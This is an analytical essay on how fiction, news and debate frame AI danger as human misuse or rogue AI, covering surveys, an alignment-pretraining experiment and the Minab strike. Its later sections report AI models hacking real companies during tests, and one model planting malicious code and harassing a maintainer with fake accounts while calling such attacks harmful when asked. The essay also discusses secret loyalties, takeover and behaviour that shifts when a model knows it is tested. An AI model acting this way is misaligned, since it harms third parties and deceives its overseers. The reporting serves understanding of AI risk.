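If readers distinguish between the dangers, the story about the president should raise support for the first rule more than the story about the rogue AI does, and the story about the rogue AI should raise support for the last rule more. If every story raises support for all four rules by the same amount, readers are probably reacting to AI in general.

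A fifth proposal, to let only the national government run the most powerful AI, would be the most revealing. Readers of the story about the president's coup have good reason to oppose this proposal. If the story increased support for it anyway, that would show that a warning about the people who control AI can end up strengthening them.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between any two groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should also offer a real petition for each rule, record who signs, and survey everyone again two months later.

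## Fiction: which danger stories tell, and what they do to viewers and officials

The most famous stories about dangerous AI feature an unstoppable machine, but many also feature a ruler, army or company that wanted to use it. Experiments and surveys provide little evidence that these stories change what most people believe about AI. Their influence on a few officials is better documented, though weaker than popular accounts suggest. Stories may also affect AI systems, which learn from text that includes science fiction.

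### Six stories and their culprits

The two questions that separate misuse from misalignment sort six well-known works like this:

| Work | Whose goal does the harm serve? | Would it stop on the controller's order? |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | The Robots' own | No |
| *Metropolis* (1927) | The city's ruler's, then the inventor's | On the inventor's order, but not the ruler's |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The computer's own version of the peace its makers wanted | No |
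| *WarGames* (1983) | No person's | No |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The AI's own | No |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | The AI's own, though several governments hope to make it serve theirs | No |

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Stories about intelligent machines are far older, and the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* traces them back almost 3,000 years to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges golden handmaidens. Those machines serve their maker, whereas Čapek's Robots rise up and kill nearly everyone. But governments misuse the Robots first, buying them as soldiers and sending them to war. When the factory's managers hear of the revolt, they plan to give each country its own Robots, which will hate foreign Robots too much to unite with them.

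*Metropolis* is the exception in the table, because its robot obeys a person throughout. The city's ruler has an inventor give the robot the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, so that it can mislead them. But the inventor hates the ruler and has secretly made the robot obey him alone. Almost a century later, researchers would call this a secret loyalty. The cyborg policeman in *RoboCop* (1987) also has one, because the company that built him gave him a hidden directive that stops him from arresting its senior executives.

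In *Colossus*, an American president hands the nuclear arsenal to a sealed computer so that no human weakness can interfere with it. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection, and announces that it will end war by ruling the world. Its makers wanted it to prevent war, but not by taking control of humanity.

*WarGames* contains elements of both risks. After a drill in which some officers refuse to launch their missiles, the military replaces them with a computer. A teenager looking for video games breaks into it and starts what he thinks is a simulated war, which the computer then tries to win with real missiles. It stops only after playing tic-tac-toe against itself and concluding that nuclear war, like tic-tac-toe, has no winner. The teenager is an outsider who means no harm, and the computer is misaligned. The military's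 decision to replace the officers removes the people who could refuse an order, a change that Davidson and colleagues think would make a coup easier.

The two recent *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*, combine the dangers most fully. An AI called the Entity answers to nobody, and governments, including the American one, compete for a key that would let them control it. The hero decides that no government should have such a weapon and sets out to destroy it, while the Entity takes over the nuclear missiles of one country after another. The runaway AI causes most of the harm in the films, but most of the chases are over who will control it.

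Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) warns clearly about the people who control thinking machines, though the novel has hardly any such machines in it. It is set thousands of years after humanity destroyed them. One character explains that people had once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping this would set them free. "But that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." The prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson began publishing decades later make a machine the main culprit instead. In them, human tyrants conquer with machines and then lose control of them, and the chief enemy in the ancient war is a machine intelligence that rules over humans.

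### What a survey of 300 works found

Six stories chosen for their fame can't show what fiction usually portrays. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew on 300 fictional and nonfictional works. They sorted the ideas into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant.

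The relevant pair in the scheme is "dominance", the hope that AI will give power over others, and "uprising", the fear that AI will turn against us. The scheme therefore lists people using AI to dominate others as a hope, though it is a hope only for whoever owns the AI. The matching fear is about the machine, so the scheme has no separate place for the fear of being dominated by people who use AI.

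A later survey of the British public shows how natural this can seem. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the survey's description of dominance, in which AI might help "strengthen our military power". Most people would feel differently if "our" were changed to "their", or if their own army were using that power against their parliament.

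These categories show which ideas recur in fiction, not how many works feature a tyrant and how many a rebellious machine. Any such count would depend on what qualifies as a story about AI. George Orwell's *1984* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are among the most famous warnings about the people who control technology, and Bode and colleagues mention them as novels about technology that sustains totalitarian rule. But readers usually think of them as books about surveillance and conditioning, so a search for stories about intelligent machines might miss them.

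Not all stories about lethal robots end in rebellion. Even in *Terminator 2* (1991), a Terminator protects a boy and follows his orders. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) argued that American film and television portray lethal robots in many different ways. She was more interested in why the uprising had become so prominent in politics when Hollywood offered so many alternatives.

### Do these stories change what viewers think?

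Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters complain that this language exploits fears from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority, a political science publication.

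The experiment varied whether the questions referred to "killer robots" and whether people gave their opinion of the weapons before or after saying which hit films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which would have put science fiction in their minds. Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

Because the researchers controlled the wording and the order, these results are direct evidence about cause, and strong evidence against the idea that a scary label produces most of the opposition. They don't rule out a small effect, since a comparison between two groups of about 500 people could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. Reminding people of films is also a much weaker treatment than a lifetime of watching them.

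People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call this a strong effect among science fiction fans. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, and people who already worry about technology may enjoy films about it going wrong. The effect of question order is better evidence that films influence opinion, because the researchers varied the order deliberately, but it concerns a small part of the sample.

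People's own explanations are consistent with the main result. When asked why they feared letting machines decide to kill, few respondents mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who have sources of information about weapons other than films. Carpenter concluded that campaign groups were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". People don't always know what has influenced them, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment.

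Opposition to autonomous weapons also doesn't show which danger people have in mind. Someone might support a ban because they fear that the weapons will attack the army using them, or that the army will use them against its own citizens.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), at the University of Texas at Austin, looked at AI more broadly in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. They first held focus groups with university staff and with students of film and computer science, where they showed clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films and discussed whether such things could happen. Only one participant thought a doomsday like *The Terminator*'s was realistic, but that person expected an AI to ruin the world by accident while optimizing some product. The groups more often worried about bias, privacy and surveillance.

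The researchers then surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. When asked to tick everything AI could do, 532 people chose running surveillance on people and 228 chose taking over the world. Viewers evidently remember friendly machines too, because more people said "helpful robots" came to mind when they thought of AI (647) than "killer robots" (527).

People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could run surveillance (odds 1.39 times as high), but so were people who followed the news (odds 1.57 times as high). If films drew attention to robot uprisings and away from people who misuse AI, we would expect entertainment to be linked to belief in a takeover rather than in surveillance.

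Another comparison in the same survey seems to support the worry about films, though part of that support looks weak. Nader and colleagues report that people who found portrayals of AI realistic were more likely to believe in a takeover and less likely to believe in surveillance. In the published counts, 24% of those who found the portrayals realistic believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who found them unrealistic. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005, but a standard test on those two groups alone gives about 0.19, so the gap could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference over surveillance is much stronger, with 45% of the first group believing in it compared with 59% of the second.

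That second result could mean that believing films distracts people from what governments and companies do with AI. It could equally mean that people who know little about current technology both trust films more and hear less about surveillance. People who believed films were also far more optimistic about AI's future, which would be surprising if films had frightened them. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at a single moment.

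Viewers of frightening stories can even be enthusiastic about the technologies in them. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable, two technologies that films often show going badly. Those who watched more science fiction tended to support both more, although following science and technology news predicted support more consistently. This too is only a correlation, and neither technology is AI, but it is a reason not to assume that menacing portrayals make viewers hostile.

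### A fear the categories left out

Bode and colleagues came closest to asking which danger people take from fiction. In December 2022 and January 2023 they surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. They described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked which ones people knew and which had influenced them most. They then asked people to say in their own words what the stories left out.

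Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one people most often said had influenced them. Uprising came next in influence except in Japan, where 34% said none of the stories had influenced them. The survey's wording makes it hard to tell whether stories about human power influenced people more than stories about rebellion. It described dominance as smarter weapons that could "both attack and protect the humans which created them", so a respondent could have been thinking of a national army, a dictator or a robot that attacks its makers.

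In the open answers, many people, especially in the United States, raised a concern that the researchers labeled "malice": that the wrong people would use AI for bad purposes. One American wrote that "one powerful person having control of weaponised AI could be very dangerous". A French respondent expected a few power-hungry people to misuse AI, as with any other technology. Bode and colleagues suggest that this fear of human misuse competes with the fear of an AI uprising, and that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than people assume.

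The label "malice" covers both a terrorist and a president, as "humans" does in the Quinnipiac question. The researchers also interpreted the answers rather than testing them statistically, and they found no single theme prevalent in any country. The study is good evidence that some people think of human culprits without prompting, even straight after reading about a machine uprising, but it can't show how many do.

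The evidence is weaker still on whether fiction affects support for regulation. Asked directly, 57% of respondents in India, 51% in the United States and 39% in France said that portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their views on regulating them. In Japan, 51% were unsure. But when then asked how, between 42% (in the United States) and 76% (in Japan) said they didn't know. Most of those who supported regulation did not mention popular culture, and Bode and colleagues decline to make a firm judgment.

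One French respondent credited the Swedish television series *Real Humans* with showing the need for laws "to control the abuses of AI as well as human ones".

None of these studies randomly assigned people to watch different films, so they do not show whether watching *Metropolis* makes people worry more about rulers and watching *The Terminator* makes them worry more about machines.

### Presidents and campaigners

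A film that has no measurable effect on the public could still matter if it affects one powerful person. The best-known example is Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, recounts that a few days later Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. The general looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

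The film quite likely prompted the question, since Reagan brought up the plot himself, and the question plausibly sped up the directive. But experts inside the government had worried about computer break-ins since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's screenwriters. The officials who drafted the directive had their own reasons for wanting it, and fifteen months left time for many other influences. The film probably moved a known problem up the president's list rather than creating a policy that would not otherwise have existed.

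*WarGames* shows a military that removes human judgment from nuclear war and a computer that won't stop, but Reagan asked about the hacker. The directive dealt with misuse by outsiders, and it did so by giving more power to a controller, the National Security Agency, which got a leading role in protecting computers across the government. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency so much authority over civilian systems, and a 1987 law moved much of that work to a civilian agency.

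The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. In October 2023, when Biden signed a major executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about, which leaves open the possibility that he was already worried. Reed also described Biden's reaction to real uses of the technology, namely fake images of himself and software that clones voices. On July 21, nine days after the film opened in the United States, the White House announced that it was preparing an order, so the work had almost certainly begun without the film's influence.

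It is also unclear from Reed's anecdote which danger worried Biden. It might have been the Entity itself, or the governments trying to own it, including the US government.

*How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes popular culture references as "rhetorical repertoires" that American defense officials draw on when they discuss what AI means for war. The article warns that talk of Terminators may distract from duller uses of AI, such as data processing and decision support. These uses matter for controller misuse because a government that wants to find its opponents needs good data analysis more than it needs armed robots. However, the references only show how officials talk, and an official who jokes about Terminators may still base decisions on something else.

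Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons offer better evidence of how stories work in politics. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates of the ban and took part in key campaign events as an observer. In a related blog post, *Friday Nerd Blogging*, she noted that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science fiction framing, rather than the campaign organizations. She also noticed that the silliness of science fiction softened arguments that might otherwise have turned ugly and gave people who disagreed about serious matters something to laugh about together.

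Films may influence policy indirectly. Carpenter found that the term "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage but did not change public opinion. More coverage may help a campaign get meetings with diplomats. Interviews and observation are good at revealing this kind of influence, but they can't show whether the diplomats would have acted differently without it.

### Is the danger like *The Terminator*?

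Many people who work on AI risk wish journalists would stop mentioning *The Terminator*. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute complains that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She objects that the film leads people to imagine a scheming, malevolent machine, when real AI systems have no malevolence. The journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have made similar complaints about stories in which machines come to hate us.

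skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that these critics have misremembered the plot. In the first film, a survivor explains that the military had trusted its defense computer, Skynet, to run everything, and that it then "saw all people as a threat". In the second, the operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. It isn't acting out of hatred. It attacks people because they could switch it off, which is what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. HAL 9000 turns on the crew of *2001* for much the same reason, after they discuss disconnecting it and so threaten its mission.

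The defense is right about Skynet's motive but less persuasive about the rest of the film, as skluug partly concedes. The time travel is absurd, and the war is fairly even, whereas people would have little chance against a far more capable AI. Other researchers expect a slower loss of control, with no single moment when a machine decides to attack. Still, skluug thinks it is more honest to say the danger resembles the film than to deny it and then describe something that sounds exactly the same.

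Neither side of this argument says much about the people who control AI. The backstory of *The Terminator* includes a government that handed its weapons to a machine, but once the war starts every human is a victim. Someone who took the film as a complete guide to AI risk would learn to fear Skynet and to trust anyone fighting it, even a president who commanded his own robots.

The picture that accompanies many articles is more misleading than the plot. It usually shows a metal skeleton with red eyes, which is one of Skynet's soldiers rather than Skynet. An obedient robot in a dictator's army could look identical. When an editor puts that picture above an article about autonomous weapons, which governments will command, readers can't tell whether to worry about the robot or the person who sent it.

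*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a different objection to such stories. Some of the experts interviewed complained that popular tales of superintelligence distract from what AI can do now. One said that such scenarios are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such a distraction in their experiments, though a two-hour film may affect viewers differently from five headlines.

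*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) is more hopeful about the genre. It accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful technology, but argues that fiction also lets the public examine a frightening scenario and decide whether it is plausible. Some fears will turn out to be unfounded, and others that sounded far-fetched will get a fair hearing. People need stories about both human misuse and AI acting on its own to examine both dangers this way. The Future of Life Institute has sponsored contests for fiction about AI, but its stated aim is to encourage hopeful futures, which won't necessarily make fiction more accurate about where the danger comes from.

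### Stories as training data

Fiction might also affect how AI systems behave, partly through their users. Scientific American describes research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange that seemed to confirm their fears.

A more direct way is through training. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, in a stage called *pretraining*, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. If most of the text about AI describes systems that deceive people and seize power, a model playing the part of an AI system may imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only the training text about AI.

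The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including science fiction characters such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision and chose either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the total. All four models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Some questions used scenarios from the artificial documents, and others used scenarios those documents didn't cover.

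| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, same scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. Adding examples of misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by only six points, and had no effect in scenarios the documents hadn't covered. Removing discussion of AI helped, but much less than adding examples of AI systems behaving well. People worried about the influence of *The Terminator* on AI would therefore do better to write more stories about trustworthy AI than to keep the film out of training data.

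Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same training as assistants. When they instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained with misaligned examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Seeing bad behavior early may have made it easier to train away, though the researchers aren't sure. In other runs, they added the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, and some of the harm lasted.

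This evidence is causal, because the researchers controlled what each model learned from. But the models were much smaller than leading ones, the researchers had the resources for only one run of each version, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Training on the aligned examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

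The experiment does not show how much of the effect, if any, comes from fiction. The artificial documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The filter removed sober discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots.

The questions also concern only one of the two dangers, AI acting on its own. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values, and the aligned answer is to follow the developers. A model could choose that answer every time and still help those developers overthrow a government. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that any method for shaping a model's values could also align it with the values of "bad actors". To find out whether stories can protect against misuse by the people who control a model, researchers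 would have to train one on stories about AI systems that refuse a ruler's unlawful orders, then test whether it refuses such orders too.

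## News and public debate: who or what gets the blame

In public debate about AI, people often use one danger to dismiss the other. Some say that because people misuse AI, nobody needs to fear AI itself. Headlines can also blame a machine for its operators' failures, or mention only the machine or only the operators when both contributed. Readers who are misled about the cause are likely to support the wrong remedy.

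### What podcast guests argue

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes what guests said about AI risk across 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, from 2018 to March 2026. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. This yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral).

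The models then grouped arguments that told the same causal story, and the researchers sorted the stories under the questions that seemed to divide the two sides. One question was whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI:

| Side | Causal story | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | AI is a tool with no will of its own, so the danger comes from people who misuse it | 8 |
| Optimists | AI's real harm is to worsen existing social and economic problems | 4 |
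| Pessimists | A few organizations or states use powerful AI to control everyone else | 7 |
| Pessimists | AI helps malevolent people cause a catastrophe | 3 |
| Pessimists | Five other stories, such as the arming of robots | 6 |

"Optimist" is a slightly misleading label here because it refers only to existential risk, so a guest who expects governments to use AI for mass surveillance could still count as an optimist. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, said that current risks have more to do with unreliable systems and human misuse than with AI being too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

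Both sides therefore worry about people, but they differ over whether that worry replaces the fear of autonomous AI or adds to it. For the pessimists, concentrated power adds to other dangers. Their most common scenario, which appeared in 14 arguments from 12 guests, was a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little sign that one fear displaces another in readers' minds, but the optimists in this debate deliberately replace the fear of autonomous AI with worry about people. Their inference depends entirely on the premise that AI has no agency, and the frequency of human misuse is not evidence for or against that premise.

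Some guests address several dangers at once. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, concluded that the dangers of rogue superintelligence, AI-assisted biological weapons and AI-driven persuasion are all overstated, but for different reasons. He thinks that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones, that making biological weapons takes expertise a chatbot can't supply, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Only the last reason would do much to reassure someone who fears a chief executive with a private superintelligence, and it could be wrong even if the other two are right.

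Koçak and colleagues also paired opposing arguments to find where their premises conflicted. About two-thirds of these disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and only 11% concerned values. Better evidence might therefore settle much of the dispute, but these figures cover the whole debate on existential risk, not misuse versus autonomy specifically.

The counts in the table are too small to show which story is more common, and one host chose all the guests. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries written by language models, and they didn't check how the arguments were grouped. Some of the groups mix the two risks. The story in which self-improving AI escapes control, for example, includes the possibility that people misuse it first. It isn't clear whether the guests combined these dangers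 or the models did.

### Whom AI professionals hold responsible

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, drew on 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, the earliest from 2018. Their software identified topics from words used in similar contexts. On Twitter, the five words closest to the topic they labeled "existential risk" included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out", but no person or institution. The five closest to "killer robots" included "Putin" and "Pentagon". This suggests that people have human culprits in mind when they discuss weapons but not when they discuss extinction, though five words per topic is weak evidence.

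The researchers also interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and asked about responsibility for AI's harms to society. The interviewees most often blamed the data, which draws attention away from both the system and the people who chose what to train it on. Some developers rejected this excuse and told their colleagues to accept responsibility. Simon, who sold customer service software, thought nobody was fully accountable, because people keep building "bits on bits on bits on bits".

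Two other interviewees feared misuse but drew opposite conclusions. Paul had served on an international organization's AI ethics committee, which broke up in a stalemate. He thought the bad guy was "not the AI, but the person who gave the order", and was frustrated that colleagues wanted to make AI a moral agent. Raymond feared what an "evil and creative" person could do with an obedient tool, so he wanted AI smart enough to refuse. An AI that can refuse a tyrant helps protect against misuse, but it may also refuse people who have good reason to correct it.

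The researchers found the interviewees, all English speakers, through LinkedIn events, so they may not be typical even of AI professionals. The last interviews took place in 2023, before AI agents were doing long tasks by themselves, so some of the interviewees who called AI a mere tool might answer differently now.

### Does talk of autonomy hide the people?

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argued that the way people talk about AI causes two problems. One is confusion over the word "autonomy". An engineer may call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because nobody steers it, but a listener may imagine something like human free choice. The other is "sociotechnical blindness", their term for failing to see the people who shape an AI system at every stage of its design and use. They worried that the resulting fear of uncontrollable machines might hold back AI research.

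The same argument now supports stricter accountability for AI companies. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy blurs the difference between a system's output and someone's choice to act on it. It recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for machines, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. For example, a law could specify which contractor runs a face-matching algorithm, who developed it and what thresholds apply, instead of stating that AI verifies identity.

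Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a quantity inside a machine. They also argue that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models have agency, because blame can then fall on an opaque neural network. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent rather than a tool.

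Some experimental evidence supports the worry about blame. In Carro and Lagnado's study, people blamed a user much less when the AI had chosen the crime. But Petersen and Almor found that wording alone had little effect on average, so changing a verb in a headline may do less than these critics hope.

The critics are right that people design, test and deploy every AI system, and that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by calling its product autonomous. But the product can still do things its makers didn't ask for. Acknowledging this doesn't excuse the company, just as a dog's owner is liable for a bite without having told the dog to bite.

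The Brookings vocabulary suits a system that scores welfare claims, but it is less suitable for an agent that plans and acts on its own to reach a goal it has been given. A law that described such an agent only as software that classifies and ranks might never require anyone to test what the agent does in situations its instructions don't cover. Regulators need terms for unintended behavior, and they also need to know who is accountable for it.

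### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to 180, including at least 123 children.

Early coverage focused on whether Anthropic's Claude had chosen the target. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an automatically written entry in an international database of AI incidents, attributed the error to a military AI system, "reportedly Claude". When a speaker on Science Friday repeated the speculation about Claude, the journalist Karen Hao pointed out that AI's role was unclear and that US officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause.

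In the Guardian article *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) objected that stories of chatbots gone rogue had dominated the coverage but had nothing to do with the targeting. He blamed choices people had made over many years. According to Briefly's summary of the article, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school building as a military facility.

In September, Bloomberg reported what Pentagon investigators had found, citing officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not released. Two later accounts of that reporting, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describe several failures:

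- The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field.
- American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database.
- Staffing cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians.
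- Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform made by Palantir. They expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

Erfan's headline reduced this list to one cause, AI, even though his article described AI as one of several. The Hindi newspaper Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* had a headline about an AI "kill chain" that took 123 innocent lives. The Iranian state outlet PressTV left AI out of its headline, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). Калинин's (2026) headline on a Ukrainian site, *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of intelligence and technology"), was the most balanced of these.

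On this evidence, the Minab strike was an accident. The United States chose to attack, but nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone meant to hit a school or that an AI system was pursuing a goal of its own. Readers misunderstand the strike if they take it as proof that AI is turning on humanity or as an example of a government using AI to seize power. It does show how much harm a government can do with AI without intending to.

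Baker was right to object to the stories about rogue chatbots, but according to later findings, AI did play a part in what happened. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets, and US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or over 340 a day. At that pace, people are less likely to check an old record themselves and more likely to assume that the software has checked it.

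Banning Maven would have left the error in the database. Correcting the record would have saved this school, but not the next one with an outdated entry. In their letter to the Guardian, *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, Lawton and Mellor wrote that the phrase "AI error" "quietly removes the human subject from the sentence". Blaming "outdated intelligence" can also leave out the person who failed to update it and the person who approved the strike without checking.

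Human control didn't prevent the deaths either. Aliran's *The machine and the schoolhouse* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude in the strike. He called what happened a terrible mistake but said this use did not violate the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Requiring a person to decide helps only if that person has the time and information to say no.

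All of this is based on officials' accounts of an unpublished review, and officials may prefer to blame software or budget cuts instead of their own commanders. The findings could change when the Pentagon releases the full report.

### The hacking tests

Misconfigured internet access let Claude models attack real systems during tests, which is much better evidence that AI can do things nobody asked it to do. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

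CNN's headline in August was "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". In September, The Indian Express ran "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI". Both headlines are accurate about who did the hacking, but they omit the people who set up the tests. The word "breakout" also suggests that the AI defeated security measures, whereas in Anthropic's cases people had left access open by mistake.

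Johnson and Verdicchio's argument therefore explains part of what happened, but not why the model carried on in Anthropic's reruns of one attack despite added signs that the target was real.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This incident is even harder to blame on a faulty connection, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute says no harm resulted.

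The institute then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it about such an attack separately, its answers often described the attack as harmful. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

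Misuse seems the wrong word for this, since the testers had not wanted a stranger attacked. They did make choices that mattered, such as switching off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so blaming only the model would leave out the laboratory's part. But blaming only the testers would suggest that more careful supervision is enough. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is encouraging. Their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

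An editor could cover both parts of Anthropic's story with the headline "AI models attack real companies after Anthropic mistakenly connects tests to internet". It is longer than the usual version, but readers would learn that both the models' behavior and the test setup need fixing.

### "Surrendering human free will"

On November 25, 2026, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) under the headline "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". Madison Mills described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to the report, some people at Anthropic think humanity will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should.

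The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that leaders at two rival companies, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He opposed handing government to AI but viewed giving it particular jobs more favorably. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, reprinting Axios's follow-up story).

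Amodei also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject, and Axios stood by its report. Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so both the company and its competitors had commercial reasons to care how the dispute looked.

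The quarrel was confusing because "surrender" could mean at least four things:

| What happens | Who chooses it? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI does a job, such as driving a car | Its owner, within the law | Yes |
| People give an AI authority to govern | Voters or their representatives | Only if the AI accepts correction |
| AI systems take power for themselves | No person | No |
| A company rules through its AI | The company's leaders | Only if someone can overrule them |

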